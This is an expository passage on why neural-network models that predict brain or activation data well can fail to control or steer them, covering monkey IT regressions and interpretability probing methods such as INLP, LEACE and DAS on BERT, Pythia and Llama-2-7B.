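McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone looking at the altered images, so they had to assume that the brain's response would hardly change. That seems reasonable for changes nobody can see, but it may not always be true. Gaziv and colleagues shifted the responses of IT sites by several standard deviations with image changes they describe as nearly imperceptible, although McNeal and Ratan Murty class them as perceptible. So when a model responds strongly to a small change, the brain may sometimes do so too. Researchers need recordings to tell when this happens,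 and in Prince's experiments the recordings favoured the robust network.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap with a simplified linear model. To predict responses to natural images, a regression needs the right weights only for features that vary among those images. Control is more demanding because the experimenter changes the image in the direction of the weights, so any large weight matters, even one on a feature that hardly varies among natural images.

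Suppose a neuron responds to the roundness of an outline and ignores fine ripples in the texture. Photographs differ a lot in roundness and very little in these ripples. A regression that mistakenly gives ripples a large weight will still predict the neuron's response to photographs well, because the mistake rarely affects a prediction. But when the experimenter uses the model to make an image that should excite the neuron, the procedure adds ripples because they raise the predicted response. The neuron ignores them, so the image fails to excite it as predicted. In practice, models that fail at control do tend to produce fine-grained patterns like these.

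Testing on more photographs would not reveal the mistake if the new ones vary as little in ripples as the first set did. The ridge penalty may not correct it either, because researchers who tune the penalty on held-out natural images have little reason to shrink those weights further.

The theory also explains a more surprising result. Some models that cannot drive neurons with their own images can still predict which images from other models will. In the example, a better model makes an image with a rounder outline and few added ripples. The faulty model predicts the response to this image well because it weights roundness correctly and the image has too few ripples for its wrong weight on them to matter. The standard network's predictions did fail on the images where Prince's two models disagreed, but the researchers had designed those images to make the two predictions differ, which tends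 to bring in whatever features one model weights wrongly.

So control may be poor even when a network contains the right features, because the regression may have given too much weight to others. Wang and colleagues derive how the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the recordings determine which weights are most likely to be wrong. With only 800 photographs and the thousands of units in a typical layer, many weights must be poorly determined. A direct test would be to refit the standard ResNet-50 on responses that include some to its own failed images and see whether its control improves. Bashivan's team hoped to use responses to synthetic images in this way but did not do so in the 2019 study. Prince and colleagues plan to vary the regression method and the set of features, which would also help separate faults in the fit from faults in the network.

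Adversarial training probably helps by making a network less responsive to faint patterns, which leaves fewer such features for the regression to weight wrongly. If so, the robust network has better features for modelling IT neurons, but the brain need not have learned its features in a similar way. The theory treats the predicted response as a weighted sum of image features, whereas a real network transforms the image through many nonlinear layers before the weighted sum. Some of the unhelpful patterns may therefore come from the network rather than the regression.

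### Changing the input and changing the circuit

If a neuron in IT responds to a new image as the model predicted, the model correctly relates images to the neuron's firing, at least for images near those tested. This does not show how earlier areas produce the firing. Two networks that predicted the same response to every possible image would control the neuron equally well, even if only one were recurrent. Successful control also does not show what the neuron's firing does for the animal. If the monkey's behaviour changed too, the cause could be any of the other neurons that the image affected, from the retina onwards.

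*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) simulated how electrical current spreads through the cortex, using networks whose units have positions on a sheet, as neurons do. The researchers used these models to choose where to stimulate the higher visual cortex of two macaques during a recognition task, and the stimulation significantly changed what the monkeys perceived. Because the experimenters acted on the cortex directly, the result is evidence about what the activity there does, as well as what excites it.

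Researchers can choose exactly which units to change in an artificial network. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used this in *Representation with a capital 'R'* to show how little a predictive score can reveal about the role of the units it is computed from. They point out that experimenters can decode houses and chairs from face-selective neurons, even though those neurons may contribute nothing to recognising them.

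The demonstration began with one person's brain scans, averaged over the face area of the right hemisphere. The researchers fitted two regressions to predict this average response from the same 4,096-unit layer of AlexNet. One was ridge regression. The other was a lasso with no negative weights allowed, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to zero. After fitting on 1,000 images, the two regressions predicted responses to another 1,000 about equally well. For each regression, the researchers then set the 41 units with the largest absolute weights to zero and measured how much AlexNet's accuracy fell in each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

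Across categories, the deficits from removing the lasso's units and those from removing the ridge regression's units correlated at only 0.149. Several of the categories most affected by removing the lasso's units, such as trombone and balance beam, had faces in their pictures. Removing the ridge regression's units most harmed categories such as container ship and pole. A researcher who treated the heavily weighted units as the network's counterpart of the face area would therefore reach different conclusions about what that area does, depending on the regression's penalty.

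This agrees with Haufe and colleagues' warning that a large weight doesn't necessarily mark where a signal appears. The correlation of 0.149 is harder to interpret. Ridge regression spreads its weights over more units than the lasso does, so its top 41 may account for only a small part of the prediction. Removing 1 percent of a layer may also change accuracy only slightly in most categories. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per category, so one picture changes a category's accuracy by two percentage points, and this noise would lower the correlation even if the two lesions had similar effects. Repeating the ridge regression on a different set of scans and removing its top units again would provide a baseline. If the effects of the two ridge lesions also correlated at around 0.15, the choice between ridge and lasso would explain little of the low figure.

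## Removing and swapping decodable information in trained models

In the AlexNet experiment, researchers removed the units that a brain regression had weighted most heavily. Interpretability researchers run similar tests on the directions that probes find. They have good reason to, because two early studies showed that probes can reach high accuracy on meaningless labels and on properties that a network's training task didn't require.

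### Random labels and unneeded properties

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model's activations or what the probe itself has learned. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They trained probes to predict the real and the random tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

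| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe predicted nonsense tags almost as accurately as grammatical ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the grammatical tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The gap between the two accuracies can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). The first layer may do well because it makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

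*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task may be trivial and unlike real language. It gives the example of "love", which can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task's random tags drops substantially when the activations come from an untrained model, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

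Researchers still use the idea, choosing controls that test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate hidden states that recover an answer from those that don't. Such a probe could rely only on a state's position in the text and predict the usual success rate there, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

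A probe can pass such a control and still decode information that does not help the model with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs, so tense could not help a network classify them. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

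Probes recovered the property about equally well whether or not the network had needed it. In one recurrent network, probe accuracy for tense was 82.8 percent after past-tense training and 82.9 percent after mixed training, where guessing would give 50. Across four network designs and three properties, the largest drop was 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With training on all the pairs, replacing these vectors with random ones lowered probe accuracy for tense in the same recurrent network from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. But even with random vectors, networks that did not need a property encoded it about as well as the others.

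So a probe can find information that training never made useful. The networks' answers might still have depended on tense, though, because training on past-tense sentences neither rewards nor penalizes using it. Only an intervention could show whether a present-tense sentence would have changed their answers.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, cite both studies and propose removing the property to see what breaks. They tested BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides, as follows:

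1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the last layer's activations.
2. Project out the direction the probe uses. If w is a direction of length 1 and h is the activations, the result is h − (h·w)w, which has no component along w. A property with many values needs one direction for each.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and project out its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always giving the commonest label.
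4. Pass what is left to the layer that predicts words, and measure the accuracy.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare the damage.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a further check, the researchers gave the correct label back to the model and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label could explain the drop in accuracy.

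In the main test BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94 percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the sentence, such as subject | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
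| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing phrase-boundary information did no damage, although probes could decode it accurately. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage had a magnitude of only about 0.09 (p = 0.87), but with six data points the test could have detected only a very strong relation.

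The effects are hard to compare, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, because some removals were much larger than others. Removing the word's role did the most damage, but it took out 738 directions in a layer with 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much. Removing roles lowered accuracy by only 5 points more than its random control did, compared with 44 points for removing the 45 tags.

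The researchers also hid the word, as in BERT's training. Removing the 12 tags then cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. The removal lowered accuracy most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read the tags accurately only in the last few layers.

### What else a removal destroys

If removing directions from a model's activations harms its performance, the model needed something in those directions, but it may not be the property the researcher meant to remove. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) illustrates this with profession and gender. Suppose one activation, m, encodes a person's profession and another, g, encodes their gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of m alone. If profession and gender are correlated in the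 data, a probe for gender may put weight on both, say 0.6 on m and 0.8 on g.

Projecting out that direction turns (1, 3) into (−0.8, 0.6), and (1, −3) into (2.08, −1.56). The two people have the same profession, but the classifier now gives them different answers. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can mix features in this way even when g alone would give it perfect accuracy. Common training methods favour a wide margin between the classes, and a correlated feature can widen it. Repeating the projection can eventually destroy everything in the activations. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions using only data in which negation words were always present or always absent, so negation could not help it. When they removed negation with INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance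 if negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal.

Removing random directions doesn't control for this, because they seldom line up with anything the task needs. Giving the label back is a better check. In the example, adding gender back would not restore the lost information about profession. But the retrained layer may also learn to compensate for other damage, so a recovery in performance is not conclusive.

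Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT tests. With INLP, random removal now did more damage than removing the word's role or the 45 tags, so neither result was evidence that BERT uses that information. They then tried two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activations of all other words to the average for words with that label. LEACE provably removes all the linearly available information about the property.

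Both methods removed between 12 and 45 directions. Removing the same number of random directions left word accuracy at about 94 percent. Mean projection lowered it to 79 percent for roles, 65 percent for the 45 tags and 87 percent for the 12 tags, and LEACE lowered it somewhat less. This is better evidence that BERT uses information tied to these properties, but the effects are much smaller, with the removal of roles lowering accuracy by 15 points instead of more than 80. The objection about correlated features still applies, because the average activations for two labels also differ in whatever correlates with the labels.

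### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose judging an edit by its completeness, which is how thoroughly it changes the target property, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. They measure both with separate validation probes trained on other data. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" differently, for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones.

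If the edit is meant to turn singular into plural, completeness is p, the probability the validation probe assigns to plural after the edit. If the edit is meant to remove number, p should be 0.5, and completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. A removal that leaves p at 0.9 scores 0.2. Selectivity compares the validation probe's predictions for another property before and after the edit, with 1 meaning no change.

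Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the missing verb must agree with "boy". They tried to remove or swap the number of the subject while preserving the number of the nearer noun, "keys". In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but moves the activations to the opposite side of each probe's boundary, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Nonlinear swaps scored between 0.73 and 0.89 for completeness but only about 0.4 for selectivity. Nonlinear swaps had the best overall scores in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did in layers 10 to 12.

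Swaps may have done better partly because "boys" can replace "boy", but no English noun lacks number. Removal can therefore produce activations that no sentence would produce. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so their errors may explain some of the low completeness.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probe's boundary may also differ from the one the model uses. Its method instead changes the activations in whatever way most raises the model's probability of, say, "are" relative to "is". In Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, this gave a better combination of completeness and selectivity than earlier methods. The method is useful for controlling the model's output, but an edit designed to change the verb can't test whether the model normally uses the subject's number to select the verb form.

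### A vision transformer that counts

An interchange intervention copies activations from a run on a real input, so each copied part is at least something the network produces. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used this method on a 12-layer vision transformer that counted from one to ten black shapes without errors. The transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, CLS, supplies the final answer. In every layer, attention updates each token with a weighted sum of information from the others.

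Suppose a picture contains a square, A, and a rectangle, B, so that the network answers 2. Without B, it answers 1. Huang and Chang ran both pictures, copied the activations for one object or for CLS from one run to the other at a single layer, and let the network finish. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from individual tokens:

| Layers | Tokens | Probe accuracy for the count | Does copying change the answer? |
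|---|---|---|---|
| Early | B, or the empty space in its place | Low | Yes |
| Middle | A | Weak but rising | Yes |
| Middle | CLS | Above 90% | No |
| Final | Objects | Above 90% | No |
| Final | CLS | Above 90% | Yes |

In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the answer from 2 to 1. This is surprising because A is in both pictures, so copying a token that describes only A should make no difference.

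Huang and Chang offer a preliminary explanation based on attention. By the middle layers, A's token contains traces of the count for the whole picture. Attention in later layers uses the object tokens to update CLS, so a change to A's token affects the answer. CLS already contains a good estimate of the count in the middle layers, but the later updates can override a value copied into it there.

By the final layers, attention has apparently stopped moving count information from the object tokens to CLS. The object tokens still contain the count, but they no longer affect the answer. After the last attention step they cannot affect it, because the output layer takes its input only from CLS.

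The count was "weakly decodable" partly because the probe's task was hard. The probe was trained on about 750 pictures and had to pick the exact count from ten options using one token, while the intervention only had to change the answer between 1 and 2. Tests with more objects suggest that the middle-layer tokens carry a rough count. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's activations from a four-object picture into a picture of the rectangle alone, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 4. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, all tested on one trained network.

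### Readable from the first checkpoint

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared probing and steering over the course of training in six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. Xun used eight of them, between steps 1,000 and 143,000, and tested four kinds of task. For each task, Xun trained a linear probe to decode the target variable at the site where probing worked best. To steer the model, Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations at the same site.

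The outcome was the change in an answer score, which is the model's raw output for the correct answer minus that for the strongest rival. Xun compared the average change e with the changes from random directions of the same length, which had mean μ and standard deviation σ:

z = (e − μ) / σ

The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on development data from step 1,000 onwards in every model. Steering was null, meaning a value between −2 and 2, in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, it made the answers worse, always within the first 2,000 steps. The one improvement, in the largest model at step 8,000, disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would fall outside the null range by chance.

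Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it affects behaviour, and that the output depends on it less and less as training continues. The null results from early in training are weak evidence for this because the models could barely do the tasks yet. At step 1,000, in the four models with complete records, the answer score separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.65, so there was little behaviour for any direction to steer. By the last checkpoint, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.97, which makes the late null results more interesting.

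The size of the edit could explain many of them. The largest average effect at this strength was 0.016, which would change the odds between two answers by less than 2 percent. Random edits had similarly small effects, typically 0.004 in the smallest model and 0.033 in the largest. If hardly any edits of this length change the answer, the test can't reveal much about the probe direction. By the end of training, the largest model's activations had a typical component of 2.16 along that direction. If the two values of the variable were at −2.16 and 2.16, moving from one to the other would take an edit of length 4.32, more than four times as long as Xun's.

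Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at other strengths too. This would be a strong answer if those strengths included edits of that size, but the paper doesn't list them. The paper also reports that the effect at the end of training was at most about 0.11 percent of the typical component in the three largest models. That figure divides a change in output score by a distance in activation space, so it isn't a true percentage.

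The choice of layer is another possible explanation, since the layer where a probe works best may not be the one where an edit has the most effect. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fine-tuned a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to track how deeply brackets are nested. The probe was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8 percent), but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by 30 points. In a 410-million-parameter model, the probe was most accurate at layer 22 and removal did the most damage at layer 9.

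The direction may also be wrong for steering. Haufe and colleagues showed that the weights that best extract a signal can differ from the pattern the signal produces, and regularisation changes those weights further.

### What a failed test rules out

A removal that doesn't harm a network's performance is informative only if it removed all of the information. Jiang gives an example in which a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe uses the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the later layers use the second copy, the output stays the same even though it depends entirely on y.

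Jiang trained small networks of several kinds and refitted the probe after removing its direction. The refitted probe's accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. Two of the tasks were to track whether a sequence had contained an odd number of ones and to track the order of three items through a series of swaps. On these, removing one direction reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 percent. Removing directions repeatedly, as in INLP, reduced it by 78 to 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Random removals of the same size reduced it by less than 4 percent.

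The small effects of removing one direction were therefore not evidence that the networks could do without the information. The large effects are less surprising than they seem, because the probed variable was the answer itself, usually in the last layer. A linear output layer can hardly produce the answer once nearly all the information it could use has been removed.

In one run, a Mamba network, which updates a running state instead of using attention, still solved the odd-or-even task after a removal that left a new probe at 51.4 percent, where guessing gives 50. The network may have kept the answer in a nonlinear form. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier one has lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Other parts of a network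 may also compensate. If a thorough removal has no effect on the model's performance, this shows only that the model doesn't need the information in linear form at that place.

A failed steering test shows only that adding this direction, at this site and strength, moves the answer no more than a random edit does. Learning more requires another edit at the same site that is known to work. Jiang copied a full set of activations between inputs at layer 22 of a pretrained Mamba model. On the odd-or-even task, this recovered 97.5 percent of the difference in output, although removing the probe's direction had no clear effect at any layer. The activations at layer 22 clearly mattered, so the null result there is evidence about the direction, not the site. Copying activations between Pythia prompts with different answers would show whether edits at Xun's chosen sites could have changed the output.

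## Belief states and birth years: probes that read well and change nothing

A steering test can fail because the researcher chose a poor direction, even when the network uses the information. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied this in two networks where other directions at the same site do change the output. They fitted linear probes with different ridge penalties to the same activations and used each probe to edit the network. The unpenalized probes were the most accurate, but edits based on them had almost no effect.

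### A process with known beliefs

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained the first network, a small transformer, to predict sequences of the symbols A, B and C. The sequences come from a hidden Markov model called Mess3, a random process that moves between three states an observer cannot see. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits a symbol. Each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

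An ideal observer holds a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every symbol. The belief starts at one third for each state. After an A it is 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and if a B follows, it becomes about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The belief also determines the correct probabilities for the next symbol. If the observer is certain of the first state, they are 0.77 for A and 0.11 each for B and C. Researchers can therefore calculate the right belief for any sequence and the right output for any belief, which they can't do for ordinary text.

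Shai and colleagues used OLS to predict the beliefs from the network's activations. The true beliefs form a fractal pattern when plotted in a triangle, and the predicted beliefs closely reproduced it. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the sequences also worked on the rest. The error fell during training, which is an important check because *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that probes could read beliefs from an untrained transformer about as well as from a trained one. Shai and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations along the recovered directions would change the network's predictions.

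Emneby and colleagues ran that test on the same network, which has four layers and is 64 units wide. They fitted their probes at the final normalisation step, just before the output layer. They used all 9,840 possible sequences of one to eight symbols and weighted each by its probability, so the data contain no sampling error.

### Birth years in a language model

The second network is Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) had already used partial least squares to find directions in the Llama 2 models' activations that predict a person's birth year, and had shown that edits along them change the models' answers. Asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, the 13-billion-parameter version correctly answered 1902. Edits of increasing strength along one direction moved its answer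 from 1880 to 2012.

Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt was a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gave the decade. They averaged the ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9. The probes predicted the person's true birth year, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, from the 4,096 activations at the last token of the name. They chose layer 8 because edits had the most effect there.

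### How the edits are scored

The score, called the intervention loss, is the mean squared difference between the network's output after an edit and the correct output for the new value. In the Markov network, the researchers picked a target belief and made the smallest change to the activations that would move the probe's reading by the required amount. They then compared the network's predictions with the correct ones for that target, repeating this for 496 target beliefs from each of three starting points.

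For Llama they used an interchange. They took a base person and a source person, and replaced the base's component along the probe's direction v, which has length 1, with the source's:

a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base)v

If the source was born in the 1980s and the edited run gives an expected decade of 5, the squared error is (8 − 5)² = 9.

To find out how much any direction could achieve, Emneby and colleagues also used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. On Llama, DAS works as follows:

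1. Start from a random direction and keep the network's own weights fixed.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and swap the component along the direction.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its expected decade with the source's decade.
4. Adjust the direction slightly to reduce the squared error, and repeat with other pairs.

On the Markov network, DAS learns a rotation of the activations and swaps two of the rotated coordinates at once. Two are enough because the three probabilities in a belief add up to 1. The rotation lets DAS find a signal spread across several units, like the one in the heartbeat example.

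### The results

Of the ridge probes fitted with about a dozen different penalties, the table shows the one with the lowest intervention loss. Probe loss is the mean squared error of the readings. For DAS, it comes from a linear readout the researchers fitted afterwards.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
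| Markov | OLS | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Markov | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Markov | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.0210 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On the Markov network, the OLS probe's reading error was about a fortieth of the ridge probe's, but its intervention loss was 110 times as high. On Llama, the OLS probe's intervention loss was the same as with no edit. The DAS direction steered best there, although it explained only 31 percent of the variance in birth year, compared with 93 percent for OLS.

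The researchers fitted every ridge probe to predict the target and used interventions only to choose among the penalties, yet one of these probes ended up within 30 degrees of the DAS direction. OLS was nearly perpendicular to it. These angles are the most interesting part of the table, whereas DAS's low intervention loss is expected because the researchers trained it to minimise that loss. Running DAS from several random starting points would show how much of the angle between the ridge probe and DAS is variation in DAS itself.

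The Llama edits are imprecise, with a root-mean-square error of about 2.5 decades even with DAS. Halving the loss is also a modest result. If the unedited answers are accurate and the researchers pair people at random, the squared gap between two people's decades averages twice the variance of the decades. Moving every answer to the average decade would then halve the loss without using any information about the source. Moving every answer 30 percent of the way to the source's decade would also halve it. The second explanation is more plausible, because the size and sign of each edit depend on the source. Plotting the edited answers against the source's decade for a fixed base person would show which explanation is right.

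The table also reports no results on held-out data. This matters little for the probes, because choosing among a dozen penalties leaves little room for overfitting. But DAS fits 4,096 numbers on Llama, so its loss may be higher on new pairs of people.

### Held-out accuracy does not always reveal the problem

Researchers usually guard against a misleading probe by testing it on new inputs. Emneby and colleagues refitted the probes on 80 percent of each data set and tested them on the remaining 20 percent. On Llama, the OLS probe failed this test. Its error rose from 0.05 on the fitted data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

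On the Markov network, the OLS probe had a held-out error of 0.00043, against 0.0049 for the ridge probe that steered best, yet edits based on the OLS probe did nothing. Choosing the penalty by held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the OLS probe. When the data include every sequence, there is no held-out set, and the error on the full data always rises with the penalty. Intervention loss instead falls and then rises as the penalty grows.

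### Why OLS inflates quiet directions

To explain the failure, Emneby and colleagues worked out how much weight regression gives to each principal component of the activations. The components are uncorrelated, so regression can fit each weight separately. Write zⱼ for the value of one component on input j and fⱼ for the target, with the means subtracted. Over n inputs, ridge regression picks the weight w that minimises

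Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

The derivative with respect to w is zero when w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by n gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of the component with the target. OLS sets λ to zero and so divides by the variance alone. If a component hardly varies, even a tiny covariance produces a large weight.

A component unrelated to the target will nearly always covary with it slightly in a sample, by chance. The typical size of this covariance is σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target, and n is the sample size. The OLS weight is then about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ approaches zero.

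Take n = 8,000 and a target with variance 1, and suppose the network uses one direction and ignores another:

| | Used direction | Unused direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.00011 (by chance) |
| OLS weight | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Ridge weight, λ/n = 1 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

OLS puts about 95 percent of the squared weight on the unused direction, which accounts for only about 0.01 percent of the target's variance, while the used direction accounts for 25 percent. The ridge penalty removes almost all the weight on the unused direction and lowers R² only from 0.25 to 0.24.

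A single unused direction therefore barely changes the probe's accuracy, but thousands of them can change it a lot on the fitted data. In a sample of 8,000, each unrelated direction accounts for about 1/8,000 of the variance by chance, so 4,000 of them would account for about half. This is probably why the OLS probe on Llama fitted its own data so well and did much worse on new people. Of Llama's 4,096 components, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Chance alone would put only about 11 outside that range, so most of the other 120 probably carry some information about birth year.

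The Markov data have no sampling error, so the quiet components there must covary with the belief for another reason, which Emneby and colleagues leave open. The output layer may depend on something slightly different from the belief. It computes each symbol's score as a weighted sum of activations, and these scores correspond to log probabilities, which are not a linear function of the belief. The directions the output layer uses would then carry the belief in a distorted form, and OLS could correct the distortion with small amounts of information from other directions. This would fit the finding that beliefs read from the DAS and ridge directions form a visibly distorted triangle.

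The formula generalises Haufe and colleagues' warning that a decoder may give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in models of monkey cortex, where regression put weight on image features that hardly vary from one photograph to another.

Too large a penalty causes the opposite problem. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the components' covariances with the target, and loud components can have large covariances by chance. Llama's loudest component has a variance of 25,570, or a standard deviation of 160. In a sample of 8,000, its chance covariance with the target would typically be about 1.8, compared with 1 for the used direction in the example. At the best penalty on Llama, where λ/n is 1.25, the loudest component would get a weight of only about 0.00007, but under a very heavy penalty it could outweigh the used direction.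 This may be why steering on Llama got worse again at high penalties. Ridge regression doesn't simply favor whatever varies most, since the best ridge probe mostly ignored the loudest component.

### How much of the failure comes from the size of the edit?

In the example, OLS gives the used direction a sensible weight, but the probe's weights work poorly as a direction for editing. The smallest edit that raises a probe's reading by 1 changes each coordinate by its weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Under OLS, this moves the used coordinate by 0.25/1.31, or 0.19, which is a tenth of its standard deviation, and the unused coordinate by 0.85, which is 85 times its standard deviation. Under ridge, the used coordinate moves by 0.2/0.04, or 5. Both edits raise their probe's reading by 1, but the OLS edit barely changes the coordinate that the network uses.

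An interchange has the same weakness. If the source and base differ by 4 in the coordinate the model uses, a swap along the OLS direction moves that coordinate by about 0.19, or 5 percent of the way. For the real Llama data, the variances in the table imply that a typical swap is about 13 times as long along the ridge direction as along the OLS direction.

When Emneby and colleagues call the OLS directions "causally inert", they mean that changes of naturally occurring size along them have almost no effect, though a much longer edit might. The OLS direction is 84.7 degrees from the DAS direction, so an edit of length 1 along it moves the activations by 0.09 along the DAS direction, compared with 0.90 for an edit along the ridge direction. An OLS edit ten times as long would match the ridge edit's movement along the DAS direction, but it would also push other coordinates far outside their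 normal range, making any change in the output hard to interpret. The team therefore had good reason to keep its swaps within the natural range, but the inertness is partly a result of that choice.

Emneby and colleagues had found that swapping the components with the largest OLS weights one at a time hardly affects the output. A combination of them might still change it, so they ran DAS again, restricted to the components with the largest weights. On the Markov network, they searched the top 7, which hold over 99.9 percent of the OLS probe's squared weight. On Llama, they searched the top 100, which hold 34.8 percent. They found no direction that changed the output in either network. The search is close to complete for the Markov network, but on Llama it leaves out nearly two thirds of the squared weight. It also swaps only natural values, so it doesn't show what larger edits to those components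 would do.

On the Markov network, one component holds 91.5 percent of the OLS probe's squared weight, though its variance is only about 10⁻¹⁸. That variance may be rounding error rather than a feature of the network. Transformers use a step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and rescales the result. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) shows that LayerNorm's outputs have zero variance along at least one direction. A computer's rounding errors could easily turn that zero into something like 10⁻¹⁸.

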